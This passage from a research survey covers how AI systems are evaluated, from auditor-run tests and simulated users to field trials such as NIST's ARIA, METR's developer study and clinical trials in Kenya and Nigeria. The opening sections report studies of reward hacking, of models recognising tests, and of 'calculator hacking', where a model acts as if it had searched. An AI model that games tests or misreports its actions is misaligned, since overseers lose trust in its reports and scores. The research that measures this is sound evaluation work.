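| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 → 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 | changed by 0.6 at most |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 | changed by 0.6 at most |

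With the codebase, reward hacking fell in exactly the two pairs where realism rose. Two explanations fit this result equally well. Without the codebase, the targets may have hacked because the scenario looked fake. Or, as Slater and colleagues suggest, the codebase may have tied the auditor to a scenario that gave the target less reason to cheat. Evaluation awareness scores could have helped decide between the two, but most were already at the bottom of the scale. The judges also agreed only weakly on realism, perhaps because most of their ratings fell in a narrow band.

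The transcripts increased hacking and had no clear effect on realism. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of this increase, probably because the auditor could learn from it how to set up a task that invites cheating. In a second set of scenarios, the codebase again reduced hacking in three of the four pairs, but the effect of the transcripts disappeared. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance.

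A hacking score of 1.3 or 9.1 for the same model therefore reflects the auditor's reading as much as the model itself. Anyone who reports such a score should at least state what the auditor model was given and try more than one auditor.

### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can build tests from real conversations instead of imitating them. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Earlier benchmarks had also drawn prompts from chat logs, but Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

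The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated product and the real one, not from changes in what users asked.

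The method also tests only one new reply at a time, so it can miss behaviour that a model develops over a long conversation of its own. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

Privacy limits which conversations can be studied and who can study them. OpenAI included only users who allow their conversations to be used for improving models, so the forecast leaves out people who opt out because their questions are sensitive. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically and published only aggregate rates, so outside auditors cannot check the forecast against the conversations.

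Outsiders can use public logs instead, with some loss of accuracy. When Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure with WildChat, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is enough to identify the more common kinds of failure but not to choose confidently between two similar models.

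In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an auditor model continue 100 public coding-agent sessions for up to three exchanges each. The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits invented from scratch. In 900 audits, no target model stated outright that it was being tested, and only five wondered about it. The win rate is weaker evidence of realism than it appears, because the judge saw the real beginning of each session as well as the invented end. The lack of remarks about testing is better evidence, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

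The ICML survey also names limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing their awareness of a test, as possible remedies.

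## Simulated users as substitutes for people

Replaying a recorded conversation gives an auditor only one new reply. To test a whole conversation, the auditor needs someone to write the user's messages as the conversation proceeds. Hiring people for this is slow and expensive, so many testers use a simulated user, a program, usually a language model, that writes these messages.

### How a simulated user works

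The tester gives the simulator a persona, a goal and some facts that the chatbot does not have. In τ-bench, a widely used set of customer service tasks, a simulated customer might want a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, while the chatbot has the airline's rules and booking system. The two models take turns, each seeing the conversation so far, until a stopping rule ends it. A program then checks whether the booking records are correct.

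Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the user's message at turn t as a draw from a distribution:

y_u(t) ~ π_u( · | I_u, S_u, H(t−1)).

π_u is the simulator, I_u is what the user knows and wants, S_u is the user's way of writing, and H(t−1) is the conversation up to that point. The chatbot draws its reply in the same way but from its own information, I_a. I_u and I_a must differ, because a chatbot that starts with all the facts can finish the task without asking the user anything.

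An unreliable simulator can therefore change the test unnoticed. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that if the simulated user leaks information, invents facts or stops early, the agent is no longer solving the intended problem, though the scoring stays the same. Stopping rules also differ between studies. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), the simulator keeps writing messages until the conversation has settled its question, then gives its final answer, whereas the simulated user in the 20-turn tests of ChatGPT could not leave early.

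Simulated users cost much less than human participants. Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 for each human conversation about a maths problem and $6.50 for each one about writing a document, compared with 9 and 10 cents for their best simulators. A tester can also use the same personas with every new model, whereas a second group of human participants always differs somewhat from the first. Simulation also avoids harming participants in risky tests, such as those that check whether a chatbot will encourage a teenager to misuse drugs.

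### What the simulation has to get right

How accurate a simulator must be depends on the purpose of the audit. To check a system against a limit on failures, the auditor needs the simulator to get the average outcome right. An audit for discrimination needs realistic variation between simulated people. A developer who wants to repair the system needs the simulator to produce the same errors as real users, for the same reasons. A hospital choosing between two products mainly needs the simulator to rank them correctly.

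A simulator can match real users' average success rate without matching the rate for each group of users. Suppose a chatbot solves 90 per cent of problems for experienced users and 30 per cent for beginners, with equal numbers of each. A simulator that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, whichever type of user it plays, would get the average right, but an auditor who relied on it would not learn that the chatbot fails to solve most of the beginners' problems.

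### ChatBench: training a simulator on human conversations

Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and had people answer them with the help of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked, and most earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The main study had 650 participants and, together with two pilots, produced 7,336 conversations.

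The researchers also gave each model the same questions alone, 50 times each. When the models could reply only with a letter, as in many benchmarks, their accuracy differed from the joint accuracy of person and model by an average of 21 percentage points. When they could answer freely, the average difference was 10 points. But the correlation between free-text accuracy and joint accuracy across individual questions was only about 0.45. It would have been about 0.9 if people with a chatbot had answered just as the chatbot did alone. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone, by 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when people had first tried the question themselves.

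Only 34 per cent of conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user passing on the question almost word for word, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. Many people asked a related question instead or left out something the model needed. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had provided the right answer in only 36 per cent of them.

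They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to play the user, training it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. For each of the other 159, they ran ten simulated conversations with each chatbot and compared the results with those of real participants.

| Method of predicting joint accuracy | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: average error | Llama: correlation | Llama: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
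| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. Before fine-tuning, the simulator made too few human mistakes and so greatly overestimated how well people would do.

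This gain is less impressive when compared with the first row of the table, where the models were tested alone. The untuned simulator's results correlated less well with the human results than the results of that test did, and for Llama, even the fine-tuned simulator's correlation was only 0.04 higher. Chang and colleagues also split their data by question, so the same two chatbots, and probably many of the same people, appear on both sides of the split. Their result shows that a simulator can carry over to new questions, but it does not show that one can carry over to a new chatbot, which is what an auditor usually has.

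### Too little variety, and too much

The simulated patients in the study by Bean and colleagues did much better than the human participants. GPT-4o played all of them, with instructions to have no medical knowledge, use lay language and invent no symptoms. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with under 34.5 and under 44.2 per cent for people. The models tested alone had chosen the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time, almost the same as with simulated patients.

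The simulated patients also varied far too little to represent different people. For each combination of chatbot and scenario, the researchers ran ten simulated patients from the same prompt. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose wrongly.

The simulation also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care in one scenario than in another, real users scored only two or three points higher. There was no relationship between simulated and real users' scores for naming conditions. These estimates are very uncertain because each chatbot had only ten scenarios, but an auditor would need a much stronger relationship to rely on the simulation.

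An obvious remedy is to give each simulated user a different background. Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared three kinds of sock puppet with their 800 real users. The first had a stranger's earlier conversation, chosen at random, placed before the question. The second had earlier conversation chosen for its relevance to the question, and the third had a written profile of the person asking. For requests for recommendations, the first two produced less variety than real accounts, while the profiles tended to produce more.

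Too much variety is also an error. A profile states a person's traits directly to the model, perhaps more prominently than a chatbot's memory would, so an auditor could report differences in treatment that real users never encounter. Even a simulator with the right amount of variety might attribute answers to the wrong people, and the measures in this study would not detect that.

Simulated users have shown that a benchmark score can depend on the user's background. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users of each kind. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every score with a random history or a profile was lower than every score without either. The researchers compare the spread in scores with the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Simulated users are an inexpensive way to show that a score is fragile, but they do not give the score that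 real users would see.

### Real and simulated customers

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people attempt the benchmark's 165 airline and retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The simulators tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode" for the agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's.

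Training as an assistant may partly explain why simulated users differ from people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that language models without that training predicted people's messages more accurately and captured more of their diversity. But a simulator also has to follow complicated instructions. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or write like humans than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' poor instruction-following, not their realism. When they told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some features of its messages became more human, but its overall resemblance to people got worse.

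Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and found that changing only the simulated customer could change its score. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates with simulated customers: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. The simulated average was therefore 50 per cent by design, and the average for participants in the United States was close, at 45.2 per cent. Within the six levels, however, the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points, and these differences largely cancelled out in the overall average. People succeeded in 30.8 per cent of attempts at the tasks where simulated customers had always failed, but in only 39.0 per cent at the tasks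 where simulated customers had succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the difference at the extremes comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent will fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). This does not explain the result at the 60 per cent level as easily, but each level had only three tasks.

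The group averages are more worrying. White speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time and Black speakers of African American English 39.4 per cent. The simulated success rate of 50 per cent is almost exactly right for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. An auditor who relied on it would miss the kind of disparity that the dialect audit of Amazon's Rufus was designed to find.

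Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated ones but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. With people, the usual cause was something the customer had misunderstood, left ambiguous or only partly done. A company that studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and pay too little attention to how it handles confused customers.

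Making a simulator sound more human does not necessarily bring test results closer to those with real users. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulation methods against human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues. A judge model could nearly always tell a plain GPT-5.4 Mini simulator, with no persona, from a person, yet the agent's success rate with that simulator was only 9 points away from its rate with people. Another method, which develops personas to make simulated users more realistic, was much harder to tell from people, but the agent's success rate differed from the human rate by 22 points. The paper's proposed method, which turns recorded sessions into instructions for the simulator, came closer to the human success rate than the plain simulator with one of three underlying models, did about as well with another, and did worse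 with the third.

The evidence on rankings is more favourable. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between people and nine assistants, then had simulators repeat them. When they grouped the conversations by assistant and type of task, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Giving the simulators profiles of the individual users raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. But the researchers drew each profile from the same conversation the simulator had to repeat, and included the user's style of feedback. A user may have kept objecting because the assistant tutored badly, so the profile could partly reveal how good the assistant was.

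*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models help people manage emotions, found that the rankings from two simulators had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with human preferences. The two simulators' rankings correlated more closely with each other, at 0.93, and each simulator favoured its own model. Agreement between two simulators is therefore a poor substitute for checking their rankings against human preferences.

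### Model judges in place of users' opinions

Testers often use a second model to estimate how satisfied a user would be. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with MyScholarQA, a tool that builds a profile of a researcher's interests from papers they choose and writes reports to match. The tool first did well in a conventional test with synthetic users and model judges. Then 21 computer science researchers used it in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73 per cent of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the first test had missed. For example, a profile might treat something true of one paper as true of all the researcher's work.

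Balepur and colleagues next tested whether judges could find these faults when told what to look for. They gave four models the context the user had seen, a description of the fault and six examples, and asked them to predict whether the user would like a given piece of output. Each disliked item came with two liked ones, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four models was significantly more accurate than that. The researchers acknowledge that a judge trained on more of these users' reactions might be.

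Judges do better at predicting averages. In the study by Dou and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the human conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.83 or more with people's own, again after grouping. Grouping removes much of the disagreement between individuals. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they rated the interaction differently 78.5 per cent of the time. A judge may therefore rank assistants sensibly and still be unable to predict whether a particular person will be satisfied. Its ratings can also be too high or too low overall. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the customer service agent as much more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

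Users' opinions cannot replace an objective check either. In the same study, people judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful. Some of the benchmark's marks are probably too strict, but customers also cannot see whether the agent has changed the right booking.

### Which uses are justified

Simulated users are well suited to finding faults. If a chatbot helps a simulated teenager obtain drugs, it has a fault, provided that a real teenager could plausibly have written the same messages. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence that the chatbot has none, because a simulator that is too polite and clear may never provoke a failure that real users encounter every day.

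Simulated users are reasonable for a first comparison of many systems, as long as the differences are large. Zhou and colleagues recommend then having people do a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and reporting whether the ranking holds. The evidence does not support using an unchecked simulator to estimate how often a system will succeed with its users, whether it serves one group worse than another, or how satisfied people will be.

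### Calibration and users who change

Calibrating a simulator means adjusting it until its results match those of people, as fine-tuning partly did in ChatBench. The match holds for the people and the system in the data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that a simulator trained on past conversations becomes less reliable when changes to the assistant lead to conversations unlike those in the training data. Developers can retrain the simulator on new conversations, but collecting them brings back the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid.

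Users also change, even if the assistant does not. In the earlier invented example, the share of answers with an uncaught error rose from 2 to 4 per cent because users checked less. A simulator calibrated before that change would still estimate 2 per cent. It would also still match its calibration data, so repeating the original validation would not expose the problem.

A simulator that changed with experience, as people do, would avoid this, but current models are not good at it. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, created 300 imaginary employees and had language models rate each one's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and psychological safety over six working days. Across the 34 models they analysed, links between personality and these states were in the right direction 84.3 per cent of the time on average. But the daily ratings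 hardly responded to the day's events, with correlations of around 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published research on people. Larger models did no better.

All the models read the same daily stories, written by another model, so those stories may have conveyed the events too faintly. If the weakness is in the models instead, a simulated user could get weeks of bad advice and barely react, and a long audit would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

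*KnowSim* (2026) uses simulated users that learn during a conversation. On mathematics questions, results from the simulated users had rank correlations of only 0.25 to 0.45 with results from people, depending on the measure.

Until simulators can learn more realistically, an auditor can set the user's habits by hand and run the test under several assumptions. In the example above, the auditor would report both 2 and 4 per cent, each with its assumed rate of checking. Only observing real users can show which figure applies.

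## Field tests: designs, steps and results

Auditors have to observe real users to learn how people phrase their requests, check the answers and act on them. In a field test, real users work with a system in or close to its normal setting. Some testers ask volunteers to plan an imaginary trip with a chatbot, which is fairly far from that setting. Others install a model in working clinics and count the patients who fail to recover.

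### Four designs

| Design | What it can measure | What remains artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Invited users with set tasks | How a system handles people's own wording, and what they think of it | The tester supplies the goal, and nothing depends on the result |
| Silent running beside existing practice | Accuracy on live cases, and agreement with the people who now decide them | Nobody acts on the output |
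| Staged release to a growing share of users | Failures, complaints and behaviour in ordinary use | Little for the users, but the company chooses who goes first and what to count |
| Randomised trial at work | The effect of access on people's work and its results | Participants know about the study, and some have to work without the system |

In silent running, a hospital might run software on every new scan for a month while its radiologists work as before, without seeing the output. The test covers the hospital's actual mix of patients at little risk to them, but it cannot show whether radiologists would follow the software's advice. The correct diagnosis may also be unknown in the cases that matter most, such as when the software flags a patient whom a doctor sent home without further tests.

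A company that releases a product in stages might start with 1 per cent of its users. Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations and the first stage produces 20,000 of them. The chance of at least one such failure is then 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 86 per cent. The company still has to notice the failure, which OpenAI did not do when it A/B tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Realism and random assignment are separate properties. The medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues randomised people in an artificial setting, whereas a staged release can be entirely realistic and have no comparison group. Random assignment lets researchers tell whether the system caused a difference, and realism makes it more likely that the result will hold in ordinary use.

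### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the same applications in three ways in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms the abilities that a developer claims, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing investigates how people engage with it in regular use. NIST defines the field-test setting as "pseudo-real world conditions", so these tests belong in the first row of the table above.

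*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner it had to respect dietary restrictions, and in Pathfinder it had to give accurate travel information.

The appendices that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report show how much the three levels differed. The scripted test of the meal planners consisted of eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One prompt added a nut allergy, and another added a $50 budget. Red teamers were told to get the chatbot to break its rules, for example by including an allergen. Field testers chose their own meal and restrictions and exchanged as many messages as they wanted. In a questionnaire afterward,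 they reported how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, but the test did not record what they cooked.

The scenarios also stand in for more serious risks. NIST uses TV spoilers as a substitute for private, proprietary or dangerous information because it can safely ask people to extract the ending of a series. Waters, in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, warns that the value of such a proxy depends on its relationship to the thing it represents. The pilot did not establish that relationship. For example, a developer may well have trained a model extensively to withhold instructions for a weapon without training it to withhold spoilers.

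*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST had envisaged field tests with several thousand participants, but that the pilot scores came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Expert annotators and the testers rated the conversations, and NIST converted the ratings to risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. It published example scores for three applications. In the table below, the second row shows the average score across the five questions that annotators answered in both the scripted and the field tests.

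| Risk score | Application A, travel | Application B, TV | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Field testing, annotators, same five questions | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Red teaming, annotators and testers | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each application had a different task. Within each column, the results differed greatly between levels of testing. The travel and TV applications looked safer in the scripted test than in tests with people, while the meal planner looked much riskier in the scripted test.

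Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may perform poorly on scripted prompts, or the prompts may not represent how people plan meals. The first reason can explain very little of the gap, because annotators also rated the field conversations on the same five questions and gave them 2.84, compared with 6.30 for the scripted ones. For the TV application, however, annotators scored the field conversations only slightly worse than the scripted ones, but users were much less satisfied. An audit that relied on experts would not have revealed this.

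The overall score is the highest of the three levels, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted test. Using the highest score may be a sensible precaution, but the overall score alone doesn't show how the application did with people. The samples are also small, and Greenberg and colleagues do not rank the models because they had not yet worked out the uncertainty in the scores. The annotators' standards also affected the results. Annotators found a broken rule in 29 per cent of their uncalibrated yes-or-no judgements and 18 per cent of the calibrated ones, although the two sets may cover different conversations.

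ARIA has produced only enough data to show that the method works and that the three levels can give conflicting results. The programme does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

### Second-order effects and two proposals for measuring them

Several people who helped plan ARIA have since argued for going further. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) define first-order effects as the immediate properties of an output, such as its accuracy or offensiveness. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using the system, such as changes in how they behave or work. Third-order effects are broader changes in society.

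Like Raman and colleagues, Schwartz and colleagues argue that even a better benchmark would record only outputs and reveal little about what people do with them. They would keep using benchmarks for what they can measure, such as how often a system gives an accurate answer. But an evaluator has to study people's work to find out whether an assistant improves its quality.

This is persuasive, but observing people in context does not by itself show what the AI caused. If teachers spend less time on lesson plans after a school introduces a chatbot, the reason could be the chatbot or a new curriculum. Schwartz and colleagues ask evaluators to consider counterfactuals, which they describe as what might happen without the evaluation, but an auditor also needs to estimate what would have happened without the AI. *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no new measurements.

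Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, turn the argument into a procedure with six stages, each of which produces a document for the next:

| Stage | What evaluators do | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask the people affected what matters to them | Context brief |
| Identify | Turn those concerns into things they can observe, and choose methods | Evaluation design plan |
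| Represent | Run the tests with suitable people and tasks | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Connect the results to the original concerns | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Explain the results to the people who must decide | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Watch for changes after the evaluation | Continuous monitoring plan |

In a hypothetical example, a school worries that teachers and students will rely too much on a chatbot. The evaluators define overreliance as leaving one's own decisions and judgements to the chatbot. They then look for signs of it, such as teachers reviewing the chatbot's material less carefully, and design classroom tests in which those signs could appear.

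An auditor who starts from an available dataset may never ask what the school wants to know, and CIRCLE's early stages address this weakness. But the hardest choice is left to the evaluators, because CIRCLE has no rule for judging whether a teacher who reviews less is relying too much on the chatbot or has learned which material is dependable.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University, wants to do such work on a large scale. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of remote participants would use commercial systems to complete realistic tasks. Participants would record when they got confused, corrected the system or gave up. A program would run the same tasks with scripted messages. People and a language model would then label both sets of sessions using the same criteria, so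 FRAME could measure how far automated tests differ from human use. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular indicators, such as how much checking and correcting a system requires.

The paired design is useful because it would directly measure the gap between test and use for many systems at once. But FRAME's participants would still be invited users with set tasks. Schwartz and Waters describe this as observing AI "in the wild", yet for a transport company they suggest participants could do general tasks that require no knowledge of transport. A dispatcher dealing with a late train and an angry passenger might use the same system quite differently. Asking people to record their confusion may also make them more attentive than usual.

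CIRCLE and FRAME are proposals, so evidence about AI's effects on work has to come from trials researchers have run. Three of these trials measured quite different things.

### Experienced programmers on their own code

In early 2025 METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI tools made experienced open-source developers faster on software projects they already knew. It recruited 16 developers, as Fortune reports, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI.

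The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have needed about 119 minutes with it but believed they had needed 80. A company that surveyed these developers would therefore have reported a substantial gain, even though AI had slowed them down.

The 19 per cent figure applies to tools that are now old. In August 2025, METR started a new experiment with more developers and newer tools, but METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. Finally, it could not reliably time developers who used several AI agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks during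 the same hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes.

An invented example shows how refusals bias the result. Suppose AI halves the working time of four developers out of ten and makes no difference to the other six. The average saving is 20 per cent. If two of the four refuse to work without AI, only two of the remaining eight benefit, and the measured saving falls to 12.5 per cent. If all four refuse, it falls to zero.

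METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Some people announced that METR had found an 18 per cent productivity boost, which Bowley (2026) corrects in *METR’s developer productivity research*. Self-reported gains from the period are much higher. According to a METR chart reproduced by VibeCodeHQ, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. These estimates concern value rather than speed, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to accept them without measurements.

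The failed experiment also shows that a control group can become unrealistic. In 2025, many developers still routinely worked without AI. Once nearly everyone in a job uses a tool, a control group without it represents almost no one's normal work. Researchers can instead compare two tools, which developers would accept more readily, but this doesn't measure how much AI helps overall.

### Health workers with AI advice in Nigeria

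*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The advice came from GPT-4, according to Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026). The study included 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often treat patients where there is no doctor.

For each patient, the researchers followed these steps:

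1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it.
3. A doctor, who had not seen either version, examined the same patient, chose the treatment and ordered any tests.
4. The researchers offered further tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The doctor compared the two versions of the health worker's plan without being told which one had AI advice.

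This is close to silent running, because neither the health workers' plans nor the model's advice affected the patients' treatment. The fourth step largely solves the problem of missing answers, since the researchers tested people whom neither the health worker nor the doctor would have tested.

The health workers liked the advice. They said it helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. But the tests they ordered did not become better targeted overall:

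| Share of eligible patients | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an abnormal result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Health worker ordered an unneeded test, before → after advice | 52.2% → 48.3% | 7.1% → 10.7% | 8.2% → 13.4% |
| Health worker missed a case, before → after advice | 0.3% → 0.5% | 3.7% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 9.8% |

A test counts as "unneeded" here if it came back negative or if the health worker ordered it for someone without relevant symptoms. The advice reduced unneeded malaria tests but increased unneeded tests of the other two kinds, and none of the changes in missed cases was statistically significant. Health workers added 27 anaemia tests after following the advice, and one (3.7 per cent) was positive, compared with about 11 per cent when the researchers tested adults with symptoms.

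Part of the reason is that the model gave good and bad advice in similar amounts, at least judged against the doctors' decisions. It suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53 per cent would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 35 per cent would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58 per cent of those brought the plan closer, so their judgement improved on the rate for all suggestions by only five percentage points. The doctors are an imperfect standard, however, because they missed as many cases of anaemia as the health workers had before the advice.

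The conclusion also depends on who judged the plans. The doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans and hardly fewer in the revised ones. The researchers also sent the records of 59 patients to academic doctors, choosing mainly cases in which the first doctors had seen serious harm or a large change. The academic doctors found errors in 63 per cent of these patients' original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. For the same patients, the doctors who had seen them reported a drop of less than four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

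Abaluck and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to patients with high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risk, or the treating doctors may have known that a particular patient would not keep taking the drugs. Either way, an auditor who reviewed only the written records would have reported a clear benefit.

The form that health workers filled in affected the results too. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5 per cent of cases, yet in a survey at the end, 56 per cent of them agreed that its advice contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that workers avoided reporting errors because doing so meant explaining them in writing.

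The test was still partly artificial. The health workers knew that someone would check their plans and that no patient would receive the treatment. No patient pressed them for antibiotics, and they had no reason to prescribe more to raise the clinic's income. They mostly wrote plans that made treatment depend on a positive test, and Abaluck and colleagues think the workers may have been more careful than usual.

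### The clinical assistant at Penda Health

A trial in Kenya removed this last kind of artificiality by letting AI advice influence real treatment. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Its assistant, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a consultation and offer unrequested advice, which the officer could ignore.

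Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the assistant to 52 officers and withheld it from 51 others. They randomised officers instead of patients because what an officer learns from the assistant with one patient can affect how they treat the next. Between April and July 2025, they followed 9,347 patients for 14 days.

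The assistant did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (a ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the assistant), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without, so a clinic with sicker patients could distort the raw comparison. The adjusted estimate for 1,000 patients ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

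The positive results concern records and costs. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that it found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times higher with the assistant. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times higher. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits at the same clinics also found better records and fewer errors with an almost identical tool.

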